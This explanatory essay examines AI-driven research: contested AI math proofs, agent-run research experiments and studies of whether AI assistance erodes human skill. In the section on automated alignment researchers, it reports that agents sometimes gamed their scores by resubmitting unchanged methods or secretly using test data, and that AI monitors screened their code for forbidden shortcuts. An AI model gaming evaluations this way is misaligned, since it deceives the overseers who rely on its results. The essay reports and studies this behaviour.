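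A new pandemic would presumably qualify as an exception. A cancer that kills the same number of people every year might not, though each death is just as bad. If common diseases count as exceptional, the exception could cover much of medical research; otherwise, patients with those diseases bear most of the harm from the rule. Heidari and Mohseni leave that decision to the democratic process, which also takes time.

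### Experts, colleagues and older tools

Scientists already trust results they could not derive themselves, so objecting when the source is a machine may seem inconsistent. The philosopher Ortmann argues that relying on AI requires only that it has proved reliable. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when a biologist trusts a statistician, someone still understands the result, and others can question that person and hold them to account, whereas nobody understands an unexplained AI proof. The difference is real, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks science needs only reliable knowledge.

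An AI system that could explain and defend its proof would be harder to exclude. In *Science Needs Scientists*, the physicist Iulia Georgescu follows de Regt in holding that a theory is intelligible only to scientists with the skills to use it fruitfully. A reader asked in response why another layer of AI tools could not have those skills. Heidari and Mohseni's argument would apply even if it could. They hold that science serves human ends, so if an AI system understood the world and people did not, people would still be unable to contest what it did. They also point out that professions cannot discipline AI systems as they do their members, because AI systems have no reputations at stake. If that changed, they say, the community would have to decide how to share direction of research with AI systems.

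Science has also lost understanding before. Few researchers could work out by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when people stopped doing a task, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers. Earlier tools also automated single steps, but AI can take over the whole process, including the criticism that would expose its errors. The four-colour theorem fits this reply, since Appel and Haken devised the proof's strategy themselves. The reply is less helpful for deciding when a loss has become serious. Heidari and Mohseni would measure the loss by the gap between verified and understood findings, but leave each field to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

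### When prediction is enough

Many scientists work without the deeper explanation. Yang–Mills theory underpins modern particle physics, although mathematicians have long lacked a proof that it is well defined. Hindustan Times reports that many physicists think the question matters little, because the theory's predictions match the data. In psychology, Yarkoni and Westfall argued in 2017 for putting accurate prediction ahead of causal explanation.

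This position has a lot in its favor. Testing predictions is one of the best protections against the illusions that Messeri and Crockett describe, because a prediction can visibly fail even when a whole field is satisfied with a wrong explanation. A patient who recovers also has what she wanted, even if no one can explain how the drug works.

But a good record covers only the kinds of case people have tested. If a drug's side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a one-in-four chance of including even one case, yet if ten million people took the drug, about a thousand would have the side effect. Researchers who understood how the drug works might have known to look for it. Monitoring patients after approval would also help, and a sufficiently good AI system might predict the side effect itself. If it could do so reliably, the practical case for human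 understanding would be much weaker, and the argument would depend on whether understanding and self-government are worth accepting worse results.

### AI scientists in reformed institutions

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, want to develop AI systems that propose and test hypotheses on a scale people cannot match. Several of them helped build one such system, Denario, so they have an interest in its success. In one demonstration, Denario independently found the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of a mathematical defect.

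They agree with Heidari and Mohseni that science aims to understand nature and that people remain responsible for working out what results mean. But they expect the volume of machine-written papers to overwhelm existing institutions unless those institutions change. They suggest that journals could require AI-assisted papers to include code that others can rerun, and that automated checks could leave reviewers free to judge ideas. They also want funders to support unfashionable methods, because groups that all use the same models may converge on the same approaches. These reforms would make it easier to verify results and trace how researchers produced them. A rerun can confirm a calculation without helping anyone understand it, so Heidari and Mohseni would still want people to explain the result.

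The two papers differ more in the reasons they give for why scientists will still be needed. Jimenez and colleagues think AI excels at exploring ideas latent in existing knowledge, while people at their best create new conceptual frameworks. Better AI systems could prove this claim about ability wrong. Jimenez and colleagues' paper dates from June 2026, and by October Moshkovitz was trying to make sense of a code she described as "alien".

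## How much research AI can do without people

Mathematics is the easiest place to test whether AI can replace human researchers, since a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can often check it. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found published solutions he had missed. Within a year, AI systems were solving problems on Bloom's list that nobody had solved before.

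### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems, and the 63% of families that OpenAI counts as fully solved cover about 6%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

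How much people helped is uncertain. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, which would mean people supplied little beyond the question. But the company did not release the prompts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until other people can use the model to repeat the results. At least two prominent results did not follow the standard procedure. One is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and the other concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

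People may not even have supplied all of the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model did. OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked.

Readers have to find any errors in the 58% of main results that lack a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had ruined an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The withdrawn and revised papers make up 17 of the 722, or about 2%. The true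 error rate could be much higher, because few people can have read the papers closely by then. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while OpenAI credits its own audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

Outside mathematicians have assessed individual papers, and their verdicts vary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed him them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among those without a Lean proof.

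The number theorist Dongryul Kim has already found the Hodge result useful because it removes technical complications from his work. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a late-November Financial Times report, adds that nobody had yet checked the proof and that Kim did not know whether anyone understood it. If the proof is wrong, any work of his that relies on it will need another basis.

### Larger claims since October

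On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle can sweep out as it turns, to any number of dimensions. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for both. The third is a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has kept this 1,147-page argument private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it, so outsiders can't yet check it.

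Mathematicians could check Anthropic's largest claim much sooner. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

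Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof-checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Using several programs helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The checked proof covers the original hypothesis but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims.

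OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did not match its Lean code. Alpöge avoided such a mismatch by not publishing a full written proof.

Alpöge did contribute to the mathematics, though. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. By his own account, he replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude then determined how many the argument needed. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

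The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but it has not decided whether to pay Alpöge. Its president told the BBC that the rules predate AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge, a specialist, chose the approach and supplied one of its main ideas, so the proof is better evidence of what a mathematician can do with AI than of what AI can do alone.

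### A fixed budget for 68 open problems

A company that announces its AI's successes can leave out the failures, the cost and the help it gave the AI. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoided this by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. From 652 open problems on his website, Bloom chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Each had to be important enough that a person who solved it could publish the solution in a high-level journal. The final list had 68 conjectures, stated in Lean.

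Five AI models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had no internet access or human guidance but could search a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra's run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more. Computing for the five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, or $44,000 each, though some of that money went on solving the same problems again. They also ran 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems, and all failed.

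One of the extra solutions settled a problem Erdős posed in 1931, probably the oldest he left open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Doubling each time gives a set of n numbers whose largest member is 2^(n−1), but the largest member can be slightly smaller, as in 3, 5, 6, 7. Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest member is below that fraction of 2^n. Bloom found the argument more natural once he had restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, so he did some of the work of understanding it himself.

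The 3% score may understate Astra's ability, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Others have also had more success with the same 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI has not published the cost of each solution, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from a better model rather than more spending.

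Adamczewski and Bloom add that their test measures only how well AI solves problems that people have already posed. In much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI much more of the research to do. They took the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was prepared for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the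 agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6.

They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, reviewed the literature and repaired crashed machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. People fixed a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but did not help with the research questions.

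The agents were much worse at judging what to do next. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested a few signals inside the model, found nothing useful and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer had also objected that six failed statistics could not establish the conclusion. But the agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of trying something new, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

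Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models on more papers. The rejections may not remain typical for long, given how quickly results in mathematics have changed.

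### The same model with a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when it had a clear measure of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used it to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller AI models, including deception and flattery. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their code and results. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on the smaller model for about half an hour, and saw the score before trying again.

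Three to five public tests measured each behaviour. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which gives lower scores for uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 30%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average, and a method that made no improvement on one test would score zero.

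The best method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on a test the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This makes it less likely that the agents had only learned to satisfy particular tests.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour each, five agents would have cost roughly $130 by then, not counting the computers that trained the models. A researcher paid $150 an hour would have cost $1,200 for eight hours.

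But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest between people and AI. A fairer test would let researchers revise their ideas for as long as the agents did.

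People also chose the behaviours, selected the tests and wrote the rules against cheating. The rules were necessary because agents sometimes cheated, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, or by secretly using test data. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. But once people had set up the task, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

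Alignment research includes many tasks that nobody can score this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI's work on such tasks could be convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Experts could easily see that the papers by Kirgis and colleagues' agents were bad, but a more capable agent might make mistakes that are harder to find.

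### Whose discovery it was

To judge how much an AI did alone, we also need to know what people had done before it started. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, Claude started from much more than the published literature.

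Mathematicians had a similar complaint about ten results that OpenAI released in August. The company had said nobody had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade. According to Scientific American, experts who read the paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing that work. A Lean checker would not catch this, because it tests whether an argument is valid, not where its ideas came from.

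Human researchers constantly borrow ideas, and borrowing does not make a result less useful, but it does matter for forecasts of AI research. If AI systems mostly finish what people have nearly completed, their output could slow as that work runs out, unless they can also start new lines of work. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called even the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, since it relies on structures that people built.

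### What the companies measure in their own laboratories

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how their own researchers use AI. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The company has also found no sustained twofold acceleration of its research. This is compatible with the 26% figure, because if 26% of the work took no time and the rest went at its old speed, research would run only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably speeds up some of the other 74% as well, but the total time would still have to halve for research to go twice as fast.

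The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

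These figures cannot show which company is ahead. Anthropic estimates the share of its research that Claude leads, while OpenAI tests whether its system can do tasks of a certain difficulty. A laboratory could pass OpenAI's test even if AI led very little of its work. Both companies also report on themselves and have products to sell, although Anthropic's finding about acceleration does little to help its sales.

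### More output and more progress

The amount of work done with AI can grow much faster than the value of the results. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) that downloads did not rise to match. Releases and downloads are rough measures of value, since some programs matter far more than others, but they reflect what users want better than lines of code do.

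Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Kirgis study, made a similar argument about science in their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* They pointed out that the number of papers has grown enormously without a matching rise in progress. If writing papers is not what holds science back, tools that produce more of them may make things worse.

Human review is one place where the extra work accumulates. About 216 of OpenAI's 372 main results have no complete Lean proof. The model took an average of three hours per result, or about 27 days of computing for 216 results. If a specialist could check one a week, which seems optimistic for some of them, checking them all would take over four years of full-time work. Many specialists can share the job, but each result needs someone who knows its field and is willing to put other work aside. Kirgis and colleagues faced the same limit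 on a smaller scale. They could study only two papers because each needed days of review by an expert on its exact question.

The obvious remedy is to let AI do more of the reviewing. Chen and colleagues did this because their agents proposed far more methods than people could check by rerunning them. One AI monitor read each method's code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that human experts later raised, but listed them among so many minor complaints that the agents gave every complaint similar weight. Both papers reviewed in that experiment were bad, so it could not show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

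### The fields closest to AI-run research

AI comes closest to doing research without people in pure mathematics, at least for problems that people can state precisely in Lean. Lean checks proofs automatically, so a system that usually fails can still be worth running. Astra failed on 66 of 68 Erdős problems, but no mathematician had to reject the failures. If every attempt had instead produced a plausible paper that took an expert two days to assess, experts would have spent 136 days finding the two successes.

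Some software development and AI engineering come next. Automated tests can check programs, and they can score a newly trained model within an hour. These checks are less reliable than Lean because a high score may come from a flaw in the test, so people have to design the tests well and watch for cheating. AI companies also have a strong reason to automate this research first, since they do so much of it themselves.

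Open-ended AI research is further from being automated, even though it uses the same computers and much of the same code. Claude Opus 4.8 could run the experiments needed to answer Kirgis and colleagues' questions, but it did not recognise when an experiment was too weak to support a conclusion. No test can supply that judgment automatically. A field may therefore look close to full automation if one counts the tasks AI can do, yet still depend on people to decide what to try and when to give up.

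In laboratory sciences, each check can also take months and cost a lot of money, and biologists have no equivalent of Lean that can reject 66 bad ideas overnight. Researchers therefore can't run many failed tests for every success. AI can help them choose what to test, and the enzyme dispute suggests that it can contribute to a discovery.

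## Whether using AI makes people more or less able

As long as research needs people to choose experiments and judge results, it matters whether working with AI makes them more or less able. Studies seem to conflict, largely because they measure different things. Suppose a student solves 50 out of 100 problems by herself, and 80 with an AI system that would solve 90 alone. After a term of working with the system, she solves 55 by herself, while a classmate who started at the same level and practised without AI solves 65.

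Suppose an AI system lets a person solve 30 more problems while she is using it. When she then works without it, she solves 5 more than she did before, but she would have solved 15 more if she had practised alone. She and the system together also do worse than the system does by itself. All of this can be true at once, so a study that measures only one of these quantities cannot settle whether AI is good for her.

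Cognitive offloading is the use of notes, calculators or other outside help to reduce mental work. It is often sensible, since few people need to do long division by hand. But an AI system can take over almost any kind of reasoning, including the part a learner would have learned from.

### Chatbots and tutors in lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested AI in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took a test without help. The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some had an open chatbot running GPT-4, some had a version that gave hints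 but withheld answers, and the rest had just their books and notes.

Students with the open chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% lower on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127%, but its users did about as well on the test as students who had practised alone. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have overestimated how much the students had learned from it.

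The two chatbots also differed in accuracy. The researchers gave the hint-giving version the correct solutions, whereas the open version got about half of the problems wrong. Some of the harm may therefore have come from wrong answers, which a current model would rarely give on school mathematics.

Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard got a much better result in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Their 194 physics students studied two topics in consecutive weeks, one in class and one with an AI tutor, and half used the tutor first. Judging by tests taken straight afterwards, students learned about twice as much from the tutor as in class, a difference of 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations. They typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor and 60 in class.

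The results differ partly because the AI replaced different things. In Turkey it took over some of the practice after a teacher had explained the topic, while at Harvard it took over the teaching and students still had to do the exercises. KQED reports that the Harvard tutor had instructions to make students think and try a problem before it revealed the answer, and that Kestin had given it the feedback notes he planned to use in class. Students could also work at their own pace, which may account for some of the gain. The Harvard study covered two lessons and tested students immediately, so it shows little about what they remembered a month later.

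AI tutoring has also done reasonably well elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a meta-analysis of training on surgical simulators, found no difference between AI tutoring and expert teaching on one measure of skill, and weak evidence that AI tutoring was slightly better on another. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial in which an AI system helped 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 with mathematics. A human tutor checked the system's replies before the pupils saw them, and the pupils' results improved.

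### Fifteen minutes with an answer machine

Even very brief use can affect what people do next. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. The AI group worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where they could simply type "answer?" and get the solution. The researchers then took it away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. They reported the difference between the groups as an effect size:

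d = (average score of AI group − average score of control group) / standard deviation.

| Task | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | d | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, people screened beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

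The figures from the fractions experiment without advance screening probably overstate the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but almost anybody could solve three with GPT-5. They lost 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. When they screened people before giving them AI, the effect fell by more than half.

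The AI group had lost some practice and perhaps some patience, but people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Pay did not depend on right answers, so participants had little reason to persist. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow, and that people don't find out what they can do unless they struggle with problems.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the screened experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group, which had no AI. But people chose how to use the AI, and the few who said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the control group. More motivated or more able people probably ended up in the better-performing groups, even though all the groups had done about equally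 well on three easy problems at the start.

### Programmers learning a new library

One of the experiments on learners that Heidari and Mohseni cite tested working programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks in Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before, but over half had programmed for at least seven years. Half of the 52 had a chat assistant that could write the full solution, and everyone then took a quiz without it.

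The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the marks, though Shen and Tamkin give 17%. The effect size was 0.74, so the average programmer with AI scored below roughly three-quarters of those without it. The AI group did not finish significantly sooner, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, and finding errors is the skill people most need to supervise AI-written code.

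Shen and Tamkin, who did the work at Anthropic, watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
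| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged 33%. Both groups are tiny, and the programmers chose for themselves how to use the AI. The instruction to finish as fast as possible also encouraged them to hand the work over to it, though many employers give the same instruction.

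### Essays and brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), the best-known study of AI and writing, supports weaker conclusions than its publicity suggested. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 54 people from Boston-area universities to write short essays over three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, eighteen used a search engine and eighteen used neither. Scalp electrodes recorded the least coordinated activity between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups.

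Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without it and the unaided writers used it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written unaided all along, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as a "cognitive debt".

That comparison rests on nine people in each group, and Liu and colleagues give the study as an example of evidence from a small sample. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the others had already done it three times, so the difference could simply reflect practice. In a published comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues also questioned the analysis of the brain recordings and pointed to inconsistencies in the reported results.

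The study's measures also do not establish that people became less able. A person who pastes in a paragraph will not remember it, but that does not make her a worse writer next year. Brain connectivity may be weaker during a task simply because the task is easier. The study does show that people who let ChatGPT write for them engage less with the essay, which is a reason to expect them to learn less from it.

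### Doctors with decades of experience

These experiments all concern skills that people were practising or learning. The main evidence on losing a skill one already has comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system in late 2021 that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and then switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

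Before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%. That was about three points higher than on days without AI. It was also about three points lower than at the same clinics a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier trials of such systems may have come from doctors doing worse when the AI was off.

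The fall has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics saw patients from their waiting lists instead, so the number of procedures in the study nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. One clinic started with an unusually high rate of 39.7% and fell furthest, which would be expected if its earlier rate was partly luck. Without that clinic, the fall is from 24.7% to 20.2%, which is no longer statistically significant. But removing the clinic with the largest fall was bound to shrink the average fall, and rates fell at all four clinics. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

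*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss. Larger studies have measured detection with the tool. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals, where an AI device raised detection among doctors at every level of skill. Patients whose doctors always have the device may be better off even if the Polish finding is right. Patients whose doctors sometimes work without it would depend on skills that those doctors now use less.

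### Go players who studied with a stronger program

Professional Go players have had superhuman programs for longer than almost any other experts, and their play has improved. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, defeated leading professionals in 2016 and 2017. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves were more likely to be good.

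Tournament rules forbid players to consult a program, so tournament play is unaided. At home, players review their games with programs such as Leela Zero and KataGo, which estimate the chance of winning after each possible move and predict the moves that would follow. A player can see where she went wrong, test her own ideas against the program's, and explore what happens if the opponent answers differently.

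Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2025), found that the improvement was greatest early in the game and among younger players. Early moves are also the easiest to memorise, so some of the improvement may come from recalling openings that the programs favour. A program of the same kind also judged the moves, so copying its style would count as better play. Even so, players who copied without understanding would soon struggle against an opponent who departed from the memorised moves.

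### Whether a person still adds anything

As in chess, a person can become more able and still make a stronger machine's decisions worse. The person has benefited from the machine if the two together score higher than the person alone. Judged by its results, the pair is worth having only if it also scores higher than the machine alone.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Human-AI pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone. Pairs beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. The latest of these experiments appeared in mid-2023, so most used AI systems much weaker than today's.

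Studies with GPT-4 and similar models mostly continued the pattern. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with ordinary references 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 members of the public what might be wrong in a described medical case. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people who consulted them named one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Users left out important details and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion.

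A better procedure narrows the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had doctors and a GPT-based AI system make separate diagnoses. The system then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors who worked this way scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for doctors with ordinary references. The system alone scored 90%, so the doctors benefited a good deal from its help but did not measurably improve on its performance.

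One reason is that people find it hard to reject a wrong suggestion. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the rating was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Expertise gave some protection, which is a reason to preserve it, but the protection was far from enough.

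Unlike a diagnosis, though, a research question often has no single right answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did relatively better at creating things such as text and images than at making decisions. The evidence from research itself is mixed. Alpöge's ideas helped Claude with the Riemann proof, but human starting ideas gave Chen and colleagues' agents no advantage.

### Trying first, asking why and practising alone

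The learning experiments suggest some conditions under which people gain from AI, though few tested a condition by itself. Students using the Harvard tutor and Go players reviewing their games both attempted a problem before seeing the answer. This makes sense as a way to learn, because a person who has committed to an answer can see exactly where it went wrong. Trying first may matter less for getting the case at hand right. In Everett's study, whether the doctor or the AI gave an opinion first did not significantly affect accuracy.

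Bastani and colleagues ran the closest thing to a randomised comparison of AI that gives hints with AI that gives answers. Hints removed the harm but worked no better than ordinary practice. People may not need explanations in words to learn from AI. Go players have learned from programs that give only moves and probabilities, and the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's chess never saw its concepts named. But both groups were highly skilled and worked out the reasons themselves, which a fourteen-year-old learning algebra might not be able to do.

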